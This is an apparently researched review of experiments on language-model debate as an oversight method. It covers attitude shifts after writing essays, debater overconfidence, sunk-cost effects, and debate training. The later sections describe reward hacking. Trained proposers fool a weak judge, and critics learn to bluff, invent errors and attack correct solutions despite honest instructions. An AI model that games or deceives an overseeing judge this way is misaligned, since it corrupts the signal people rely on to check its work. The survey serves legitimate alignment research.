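*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the psychology studies on commitment. The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, one about the normal distribution in statistics. They then told the model that they were moving on to an unrelated task and that it should not base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point questions. In a first study of 150 runs, GPT-4o's ratings moved towards whichever side it had written for.

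The second study, with 900 runs, tested whether choice matters. In half of them, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the rest, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table gives the average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
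|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Even when told which essay to write, GPT-4o rated Putin 1.76 standard deviations higher after writing a positive essay than after writing a negative one. The gap grew to 2.32 standard deviations when GPT-4o seemed to have a choice of which to write. On the question about Putin's overall leadership, the ratings differed by about 1.5 points out of seven, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025).

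These effects are not comparable to the much smaller effect of 0.26 standard deviations that Vaidis and colleagues found in students. Lehr and colleagues compared repeated runs of a single model on a single topic, which vary much less than students do, so the same change in opinion equals more standard deviations.

Lehr and colleagues considered a simple explanation, which they call a context window effect. A model predicts what text is likely to come next, and after a page of praise for Putin, a favourable rating is more likely. They accept that this may explain the shift when GPT-4o had no choice. But they argue that it cannot explain why an apparent choice made the shift larger, and they see the larger shift as a sign that GPT-4o imitates the human need to be consistent. They also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays, and found that differences in quality did not account for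 the effect of choice.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first study three times, and in some runs the user supplied the essay instead of asking GPT-4o to write it. The ratings moved towards the essay whether or not GPT-4o had written it, so Cummins and colleagues see no reason to speak of dissonance. However, they did not vary whether the model had a choice, so they did not directly test the finding that Lehr and colleagues rely on most. They respond to that finding by arguing that small changes in the wording of a prompt often have large and unpredictable effects.

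In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they ever took GPT-4o to be sentient, and say that new data refute the objection. The dispute about choice matters little for a debater with an assigned side. The relevant result is that both an assigned essay and an essay from someone else moved the ratings. In a debate, about half of the text comes from the opponent, so Bob's context also contains Alice's case, a counterweight that is missing from an essay study.

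The effect also depends on how researchers set up the model. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, a 2026 study of simulated participants in classic dissonance experiments, the simplest agents did not change their attitudes in any condition. Attitudes changed only in agents built to follow a psychological theory such as dissonance.

### Drifting back to the model's own view

Taubenfeld and colleagues found in early 2024 that models playing partisans became less partisan, the opposite of what we would expect if arguing for a side made models believe in it. The models they tested, such as GPT-3.5, are now old. They wrote life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters and had the characters debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third participant had only the instruction "You are an American", so its opinions indicated the model's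 own leaning.

After each round, the researchers asked every character to rate how serious the problem was, from 0 to 10, and kept the answers out of the conversation. The third participant's ratings hardly changed, while the partisans' ratings moved closer to them, mostly in the first round. The partisans' ratings moved in the same direction when the third participant was absent. Even Republicans who talked only to other Republicans became more moderate, whereas people in like-minded groups often become more extreme. However, the characters reread their life stories before each rating, so the ratings reflect the characters' opinions and may not show what the model would say as itself.

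A more recent paper, *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* (Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello, 2026), also found drift. It tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on eight political topics. The researchers gave two agents the same strong opinion, told them to defend it and let them exchange 20 messages. Although neither had an opponent, agents often ended up supporting the other side, especially if their starting opinion was conservative. The procedure may have caused some of this drift. Whenever an agent expressed a new opinion, the software rewrote its instructions to match, so after one lapse an agent could be told to defend the new opinion.

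Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*. They gave 25 agents opinions ranging from strongly against to strongly in favour. In one condition, each agent worked alone for ten rounds and saw only its instructions and its previous reply. Agents were not given their current opinions, so an opinion carried over only through what the agent had written. The agents' opinions still moved closer together, and their variance fell by 44% on average. The models were small, but rereading their own arguments did not keep them at their assigned positions.

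The essay and role-play results are compatible if a model's answer is a compromise between the text in its context and the answer it would give without that text. GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the position of a one-sided essay it had just read. The partisan characters started far from the model's own view, and their answers moved back towards it.

If this is right, Bob's speeches for "no" would make "no" more likely, but his own view of the lease would limit the shift. Alice's own view would not limit hers, because it agrees with her speeches. The debater most at risk of entrenchment would be the one whose assigned side matches its opinion, as with Greenwald's students. None of these experiments tests that prediction in a debate with a judge.

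### Whether believing a claim helps a debater win

Even if debating does not change a model's beliefs, those beliefs may affect how well it debates. Carro and colleagues (2025) held debates between language models on their 145 questions. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

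How often the models switched to the side that a described judge would prefer depended on the setting. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would argue back, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. The judge that decided the debates did not have the described personality and was instructed to stay objective, so the experiment does not show whether pandering would have worked on a judge who fitted the description.

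To find out whether belief helps, Carro and colleagues treated each model as two players, one that argued for the model's own view and one that argued against it. They then rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player with rating *E*₁ beats one with rating *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

In debates where both sides spoke at once, o3 had an overall rating of 110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9, so o3 should win about 64% of their debates. All four models had a higher rating when they argued for their own view. The same advantage appeared in consultancy whether the consultant chose its side or the researchers assigned it, so agreeing with the side seems to matter more than being free to choose it.

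But a debater may win with its own view simply because that view is easier to defend. In one of the dilemmas, a personal trainer can lie to a client about having extra certifications. If all the models think the trainer should be honest, then "arguing for your own view" always means arguing for honesty, and the judge probably favours honesty too. The judge picked the same answer in about 85% of the debates on a given question, no matter which models were debating or which side each took. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a large part. They had every model argue both sides, which makes the comparison between models fair but cannot show whether a debater won because it believed its side or because that side was easier to defend.

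A second test gave the opposite result. Carro and colleagues took arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view and asked GPT-5-chat to compare them, without saying which was which. It usually rated the arguments *against* the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also contained more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort, which leads people to tell longer and more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this carries over to AI. A simpler explanation is that the two tests used different judges and asked different questions, one about who was right and the other about which argument was better written. Another is that the weaker side may be argued more thoroughly and still lose, as can happen when a lawyer has a weak case.

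### Whether lying is harder

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Carro and colleagues argue that their results support this assumption, since models won less often when they defended something they did not believe. But we would also expect this result if the judge merely shared the debaters' opinions.

Their questions also have no agreed answers, so the sincere debater can win without being right. If sincerity does make a debater more persuasive, that helps the judge as long as the models are usually right. But if Alice and Bob had both misread the lease and thought that the shopkeeper had to stay, Alice would be arguing for the correct answer without believing it. Bob would have the advantage because he believed his side, even though it was wrong.

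Self-persuasion would also weaken the assumption. If a debater assigned the wrong answer came to believe it, it would no longer be lying by Carro and colleagues' definition, and it might lose any handicap that lying brings. Evidence that language models persuade themselves in this way is limited. One-sided text can shift their answers, but an opponent's speeches or the models' own prior views can shift them back.

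The argument ratings point to a problem for training, because a model rewarded for clear speeches and good evidence may score higher when it defends claims it rejects. A reward based on who wins would have favoured sincere debaters in these experiments. To test whether sincerity itself caused those wins, researchers would need questions with known answers on which the debaters disagree. Each side would then have a sincere advocate in some debates and an insincere one in others, so the judge's own preference for a side would no longer decide the comparison.

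## Why debaters grow more confident as a debate goes on

In Prasad and Nguyen's betting experiment, debaters' average confidence that they would win rose by about ten points over three speeches. It rose about as much when models debated copies of themselves, even though they had no reason to expect to win.

### Ten models bet on themselves

The researchers ran the debates between February and May 2025 with ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They adapted six motions from the World Schools Debating Championships, such as one on whether voters should be able to recall US state governors. Each debater gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. It could read everything from earlier rounds but not its opponent's speech in the current round. After each speech, it placed its bet and explained it in private notes.

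Each of the four conditions had 60 debates. In the first, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that the copy was equally competent. In one of these three, the model was also told that it had exactly a 50% chance of winning, and in another, both debaters were shown the bets.

| Condition | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates in which both final bets were above 75 |
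|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies, private bets | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that the odds were even | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies, public bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

When different models met, not one debater finished with a bet of 50 or less.

Suppose Alice and Bob bet 70 and 65 after their opening speeches and 85 and 80 after their closing speeches. Their chances of winning must add up to 100%, but their final bets add up to 165. If both final bets were accurate, then in 100 debates like this one Alice would win 85 and Bob would win 80, which is 65 more wins than there are debates. We can't tell from the sum who is wrong. For example, if the shopkeeper would rule for Alice 85% of the time, her bet is accurate and Bob's is 65 points too high.

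Both sides of a debate cannot have a chance of winning above 75%, as Prasad and Nguyen point out, but two sensible debaters can sometimes both bet above 50%, because each has just written a speech that the other has not seen. Over many debates these differences should cancel out, so accurate bets would average 50%. Debaters who started at 73% should therefore have lowered their bets as they read their opponents' arguments, but they raised them to 83%.

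Models varied widely around these averages. Against other models, Gemma 3 27B's confidence rose from 67.5 to 88.3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 65.4 to 64.0. The rise among debaters who knew that the odds were even is also harder to interpret than it looks, because about half of it came from two models that started well below 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36 and Qwen-Max at 43. Most of Gemini's rise brought it closer to 50, the right answer. In the same condition, o3-mini bet exactly 50 after every opening and every closing speech.

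These bets are weak evidence of what the debaters believed. Prasad and Nguyen also had a jury of six AI judges decide the debates between different models, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of them. With that jury deciding, a debater told to oppose the motion could sensibly bet 72 without believing its own case, and its opponent should have bet 28. But the jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of debates, so Prasad and Nguyen did not rely on its verdicts.

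### Human debaters

People overrate their chances too. Meer and Van Wesep's *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* (2007) compared American college debaters' predictions of success with their results, to test a theory that overconfidence persists because confident people perform better. According to Prasad and Nguyen, these debaters gave themselves a 65% chance of success on average, with a standard deviation of 35 points. The models' opening bets averaged 73 when they faced other models, with a standard deviation of 8.

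So the people were somewhat less overconfident than the models on average, and their predictions varied much more. This may be because college debaters often know how good their opponents are. Prasad and Nguyen take the narrow spread among models as a sign that the models are less sensitive to the circumstances of a debate.

This comparison shows how confident people are, but not whether their confidence rises from speech to speech. The closest evidence comes from Schwardmann and colleagues' tournaments, where an hour of debate did not significantly widen the gap in confidence. But those debaters were predicting the results of other debates, so pride in their own speeches had less chance to raise their confidence.

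### Showing the bets to the opponent

Debaters don't seem to raise their bets to avoid looking inconsistent. If they did, public bets should rise more than private ones, because lowering a public bet amounts to admitting weakness. But when models debated copies of themselves, their bets rose by 10.7 points in public and 11.1 in private.

Public commitment in general could still have an effect, because the speeches were public in both conditions and only the bets changed from private to public. To test whether defending a position in front of an opponent raises confidence, researchers would need some debaters to prepare a case and never deliver it. Some models may also have bluffed when their bets were public while others became more careful, which would leave the average unchanged.

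It is also unclear what the models were told in the public condition. According to the paper's main text, the instructions only implied even odds, but the prompt in its appendix gives each debater exactly a 50% chance. If the models saw that sentence, the public condition should be compared with the private condition that also included it. Making the bets public would then have raised the opening bet from 50.0 to 63.5 and increased the later rise from 7.1 points to 10.7.

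The sentence seems to have been missing from the public prompt. o3-mini's opening bet in public was 72, close to the 70 it bet in private without the sentence and well above the 50 it bet with it. Other models show a similar pattern, but we would need the original prompts to be sure.

### What could cause the rise

**The betting rules.** According to the paper's description of the rules, each debater starts with 100 tokens, the loser's bet goes to the winner, and the winner receives "the amount they bet" as well. Suppose a debater has a chance *p* of winning and bets *b*, and its opponent bets *c*. If the winner simply gets its own stake back, the expected gain is

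*pc* − (1 − *p*)*b*

and the best bet is zero. If the winner gains an extra amount equal to its own bet, the expected gain is

(2*p* − 1)*b* + *pc*

and the best bet is 100 whenever *p* is above one half. In neither case is it best to bet 70 on a 70% chance.

At least one debater reasoned this way, expecting its copy to bet high and deciding to bet the maximum "to get the max dividend". Such reasoning seems to have been uncommon. Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash, itself one of the debaters, compare the bets with the private notes, and it judged that they matched in 94% of cases when different models met and in 86% when copies met in private. The rules stayed the same in every round, so they explain high bets better than rising ones.

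Confidence can also rise without betting. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) measured the probability that a model gave to its chosen answer on a five-point moral scale. This probability was higher at the end of a debate than before it, whether or not the model had changed its answer.

**Loyalty to the role.** The debaters' instructions may have encouraged them to think they were winning. The rebuttal template included a section headed "Why We Prevail", and the closing template asked for a clear reason to vote for the debater's side. A model therefore had to explain why it was winning shortly before it bet. The opening template asked why the arguments supported the debater's side, but not why the debater was beating its opponent. Prasad and Nguyen did not run debates without these sections, so their effect on confidence is unknown.

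When models were told to consider why the opponent could win as well as why they themselves could, their bets rose by only 3.1 points over the debate, from 67.0 to 70.1. When they were told that the opponent was highly skilled, although it was still a copy, their bets rose by 6.7 points. Both results suggest that models grow more confident partly because they focus on their own case.

But models can grow more confident even when they don't have to defend a side. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed questions about cause and effect and were free to change their answers. Models that kept their answers under criticism did not become less confident, and those that switched usually became considerably more confident in their new answers. Commitment to their original answers cannot explain that increase.

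**One-sided text.** A model's own speeches could also raise its confidence, as GPT-4o's essays shifted its ratings of Putin. When a debater placed its first bet, it could see only its own speech. By the second bet it had written two of the three speeches in its context, and by the third, three of five. If only the balance of the text mattered, confidence should have fallen as the debate went on, but the bets rose.

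Confidence may depend more on the amount of argument than on whether both sides are heard. Carro and colleagues found that even judges, who have no side to defend, became more confident as they heard more arguments. In consultancy, where they heard only one side, their confidence rose from 57% to 73% while their accuracy fell. In one of the debate conditions, their confidence rose from 58% to 68% and their accuracy improved.

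**A failure to update.** Debaters may be poor at noticing when an argument has damaged their case. That would explain why a high bet stays high, but not why it rises. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studied agents that discussed whether evidence supported claims. The agents' confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers given with 60% to 70% confidence.

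In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models' confidence was also a worse guide to which answers were right after debate than after each model revised its work alone. In the most extreme case, a Ministral model averaged 98.1% confidence after debating hard arithmetic problems but got 14.4% of them right. The models were trying to agree on an answer, so copying one another may explain part of the effect.

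Researchers could instead estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to each word it writes. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) found that this measure tracked the quality of reasoning about twice as well for the agent that built an answer as for the agent that checked it. If that holds more widely, a critic's confidence would be especially hard to interpret.

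The betting rules are the weakest of these explanations. The others are hard to separate because in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, each model had also written the speeches for its side. A simple test would be to give finished transcripts to fresh copies of the model that had written none of the speeches, tell half they were Alice and half they were Bob, and ask for their bets. If both groups expected to win, the role alone could produce the overconfidence.

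### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the betting experiment with models released in 2026, but tests outside debate indicate that newer models still overestimate their abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It put its chances at 61.7% on average and settled 10.3% of the problems. Letting the model choose the problems exaggerates its overconfidence, because those where it rates its chances highest will include many where it has overestimated them.

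*Blind Spots* (2026) avoided this by giving models fixed sets of computer tasks and asking them to estimate their chances of success before they began. All of them were too optimistic. On one set of tasks, the overestimates ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model remained overconfident after seeing a record of its own successes and failures, but several, mostly Claude models, became much less so. These studies suggest that a 2026 model would probably open a debate with too high a bet. They don't show whether it would raise the bet after hearing the other side.

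### Sticking with a failing choice

Growing confidence would do more damage if it kept a debater from dropping a bad answer. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people, called escalation of commitment, in which someone puts more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. The closely related sunk-cost fallacy is letting money that is already spent affect a decision about the future.

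In Staw's 1976 experiment, people played an executive investing research money in a company's two divisions. Some chose which division got the first investment, and others inherited that choice. They then learned how that division had performed and decided how to invest more money. People put the most into the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

Later attempts to replicate this have had mixed success. FORRT lists two replications of Staw's paper, *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy*, one with mixed results and one that failed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

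Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini and got the opposite result. After bad results, the model gave the original division an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million if it had made the first investment itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, it gave about $14 million in both cases. As an adviser, it never supported an executive's plan to put more money into a struggling division.

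The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision for three rounds. They escalated in 46.2% of cases when one copy was in charge and the other advised it, and in 99.2% when they were equals. These figures warrant some caution because the average investments reported for the two groups are inconsistent with the reported overall average.

In a final study, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years. It gave that division 69% of the budget on average. But the character also owned stock options tied to the division, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The study had no comparison group without these pressures, so the result could reflect the character's financial interests as much as attachment to an old decision.

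Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, looked for a sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B and found none. Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the story was familiar or invented, and whether the model had an agreeable or a sceptical personality. Across the twelve combinations, mentioning an earlier investment never changed the share of decisions to continue by more than 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. However, the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, so past spending had little chance to affect the decision.

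Earlier spending can also make a model lean towards investing without changing its decision, an effect that counting decisions would miss. In all 2,000 trials in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev refused to invest. Yet mentioning earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original version of the task, and from zero to about 9% in an edited version. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which models did recommend continuing failing projects after a mention of sunk costs.

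Models seem more likely to persist with a wrong approach when they have to discover for themselves that it is wrong. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had models answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Before a model started, they filled its context with either ten searches that led nowhere or ten irrelevant searches of about the same length. Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead-end searches than after the irrelevant ones. Qwen3-Next switched 87% of the time after the irrelevant searches, but only 23.5% after the dead-end ones. For the other seven, the rate fell by 4 to 17 percentage points, including 15 for Claude Opus 5.

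Describing the failed searches as the model's own or as somebody else's made no detectable difference, whereas in Staw's experiment it mattered who had made the first choice. The text in the prompt apparently held these models back. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) also suggests this. Small models often repeated a command they had just seen fail, and most of this effect disappeared when the transcript showed a different failed command.

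A debater with an assigned side has to keep defending it, so its persistence shows only that it is following instructions. Entrenchment is a greater risk in debates where a debater may concede or change its answer. If Xiao and Yu's result applies to these debates, three speeches for "no" would make Bob slower to give up that answer, whether Bob or another copy had written them.

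## What training to win does to a debater

Training a debater on the judge's verdicts can make the effects of arguing last beyond a single debate. It can also give the debater a side that nobody assigned. If the debater gets more reward when the judge rejects an answer, it learns to attack that answer, regardless of its instructions.

Early training experiments assigned the sides openly. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama 3 model to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. One copy defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The training algorithm compared two speeches for the same side and favoured the one that made the judge more confident in that side, so the model practised defending wrong answers as well as right ones. Even so, the judge was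 about four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with untrained ones. Training a consultant brought no such gain.

More recent experiments use a proposer and a critic. Neither is told to defend a falsehood, but the reward still pushes the critic to argue one side.

### How the reward assigns a side

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic is rewarded for each of the judge's eight votes that the proposer loses. Suppose the proposer has solved a problem correctly and the critic knows it. If the critic confirms the solution, the proposer gets all eight votes and the critic gets no reward. If the critic complains about a harmless gap in the working and changes one vote, it gets a reward of 0.125. The critic therefore does better by complaining, even though the proposer still wins by seven votes to one.

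Training turns this difference into a habit. Many training algorithms generate several responses to the same prompt and compare each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose the critic writes eight responses to the correct solution. Six confirm it and get a reward of 0, and two attack it and get 0.125. The average is about 0.03, so the attacks are above average and the confirmations are below it. The algorithm then makes attacks more likely, and next time perhaps three responses in eight will be attacks. The instructions affect how often the critic attacks at the start, but training can gradually remove that influence as long as the critic sometimes attacks and gets more reward for it.

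More generally, let *a* be the proposer's share of the votes if the critic confirms the solution, and *b* its share if the critic attacks. The critic's reward is 1 − *a* for confirming and 1 − *b* for attacking, so it scores higher by attacking whenever *b* is smaller than *a*. Whether the solution is correct affects this comparison only through how the judge votes. When the solution is correct, the critic does better by honestly confirming it only if a false attack would win the proposer more votes than confirmation would.

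The proposer is freer, because it can choose the correct answer and be rewarded for it. It has to argue for a fixed position only if the debate includes a rebuttal, in which it must defend its first answer even if the critique has exposed a real mistake.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published these training runs in August 2026. The "RLAIF" in their paper's title stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which works like RLHF except that an AI judge provides the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well. Here the reward comes from a judge's votes, so reward hacking takes the form of judge hacking.

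The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they froze so it could not learn from its mistakes. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The model in training started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

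The judge read only the proposer's solution before voting in the baseline, but also read a critic's response in debate. A single model played both proposer and critic, and it could reason privately before writing in either role. A further run rewarded the proposer for matching the known answer, as a rough ceiling on what a judge could achieve. In the other runs, the researchers used the known answers only for measurement.

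To see whether the verdicts stayed informative, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* and *FN* count the correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* count the wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.58. The proposer then learns to hack the judge, which now accepts 74 of the correct solutions and 22 of the wrong ones, and the MCC falls to 0.24. The proposer's reward rises because the judge accepts 96% of solutions instead of 80%, but the number of correct solutions is still 75.

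This is roughly what happened in the baseline. The reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. The proposer learned tricks unrelated to mathematics. One of them appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

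| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on the test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and the 45% is imprecise because only one run used known answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse. A developer without known answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so cannot stop baseline training at the right time.

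Some of the delay in hacking may be due to slower training. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate to keep it stable, and only about half of each batch of examples trained the proposer. But when they had earlier and later versions of the two players compete, both players seemed to have stopped improving after about 40% of training. Accuracy held steady for the remaining 60%, which is hard to explain by slow learning alone.

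### What the critic learned

The researchers tried two sets of instructions for the critic. In one, they called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions and that misleading the judge would be a direct failure of its role. In the other, they told it to present the strongest possible evidence against the solution and never to suggest that it was correct. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both sets of instructions. It rarely conceded that a solution was right, though it had often done so early in training.

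Many of the critic's attacks were useful. In one example, the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression and gave the value at a boundary that the variables could never reach. The critic explained why in under 100 words, and the judge ruled against the solution. But in another, the proposer correctly found both solutions to a logarithm problem, and the critic accused it of contradicting itself. The judge reworked the algebra and dismissed the accusation. The critic also quibbled about how problems were worded, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes but occasionally won a few, which is enough to reinforce them when the reward is a share of the votes.

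The critic attacked correct solutions even though it could learn to recognise them. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded it in a separate experiment for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do so reasonably well. They also tried rewarding it for leading the frozen judge to the *true* verdict, so that confirming a correct solution earned as much reward as exposing a wrong one, but it improved only slowly. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge too hard to persuade. This kind of reward also requires known answers, which debate is supposed to do without.

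All successful runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised it for going over. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer, it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players. A word limit is crude because it may also stop the critic from properly explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues concede in a post about the paper that, even with the limit, the critic made many "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge".

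### A weaker judge and instructions to mislead

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. It probably could no longer solve the problems alone, so it had to rely on what the debaters wrote. Its verdicts were least reliable without a critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when the proposer could also answer the critique. With that rebuttal added, training with the weakened judge produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal did not help.

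The speeches did not become more honest. When the proposer could not reply, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, including false claims about what the solution said, and the weakened judge often accepted them. When the proposer could reply, it also became more aggressive, but the judge went back to discussing the mathematics, perhaps because the proposer's denials prompted it to check.

Another set of runs explicitly assigned the proposer a false side by instructing it to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first the proposer obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in its solution. By the end of training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with normal instructions. Apparently it could win votes more easily by solving a problem than by hiding a mistake.

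When the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, however, it invented errors throughout training. Its instructions and its reward both favored finding fault with correct solutions, so training did not discourage this behavior. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as with a normally instructed critic.

So the reward can override an assigned side or reinforce it, depending on which side is easier to win with. But the researchers only told these models to mislead. A model with a lasting tendency to deceive might not drop it so easily, and Kenton and colleagues leave testing this for future work.

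### Better answers from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier competition problems. The judge was a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose more in debate than when the judge read its solutions alone, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version where the critic spoke last, it learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack only in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge slowed this down but did not prevent it.

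These results come from one run per condition, on problems the model could mostly solve before training. Wells and colleagues limited how much the model could write, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that Wells and colleagues did this because the problems left too little room for improvement. Even so, in both experiments the critic's reward led it to attack correct solutions, and the proposer's answers improved despite these attacks.

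A proposer can learn more from a judge that makes more mistakes, because training compares solutions to the same problem with each other. Suppose that without a critic, a correct solution would get 90% of the votes and a wrong one 60%. After a harsh critique of each, they get 40% and 10%. Most votes now reject both, so the judge has become wrong about the correct solution. But the proposer's reward is still 0.3 higher for the correct solution than for the wrong one, so it learns the same thing as before.

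### Selecting speeches instead of training

Training is expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, used best-of-*N* selection instead. They generated many speeches and favoured those that did best with the judge, which applies some of the same pressure as training without changing the model's weights. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500 per problem.

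The method lets researchers adjust the pressure on each player separately. Rank the 50 solutions from 1, the worst in the judge's eyes, to 50, the best. If we draw *n* of them at random, allowing repeats, and keep the best one, the chance of ending up with the solution ranked *k* is

(*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ

The researchers first worked out how well each solution survived its critiques, then selected among the solutions. Every solution has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1, but the top solution's chance rises to 18% when *n* is 10. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, favours the most damaging critiques.

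The critic's instructions forbade it to concede, so it had to attack correct solutions as well as wrong ones. Adding the critic still reduced judge hacking on formal proofs, and on programming problems it reversed the drop in accuracy that came from choosing solutions by the judge's score alone. A rebuttal improved results further on programming problems and visual puzzles but worsened them on the proofs.

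Selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, while picking the most damaging one made little difference except on programming problems with a rebuttal. This suggests that a critic helps mainly by giving the judge more to consider, and that competition between the players adds little. But the main results come from only 28 problems, and Arcadia Alignment could not rule out a small benefit from selection.

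Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and they consider it essential to train the critic along with the proposer. Both findings can hold if a proposer gradually learns during training what a frozen critic misses. Under best-of-*N* selection, the proposer starts afresh on every problem, so it cannot learn this.

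The results behind the average also differed between problems. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques improved accuracy because they identified an input that made the program fail. On one problem, even the strongest critiques could not identify such an input, and selecting them reduced accuracy.

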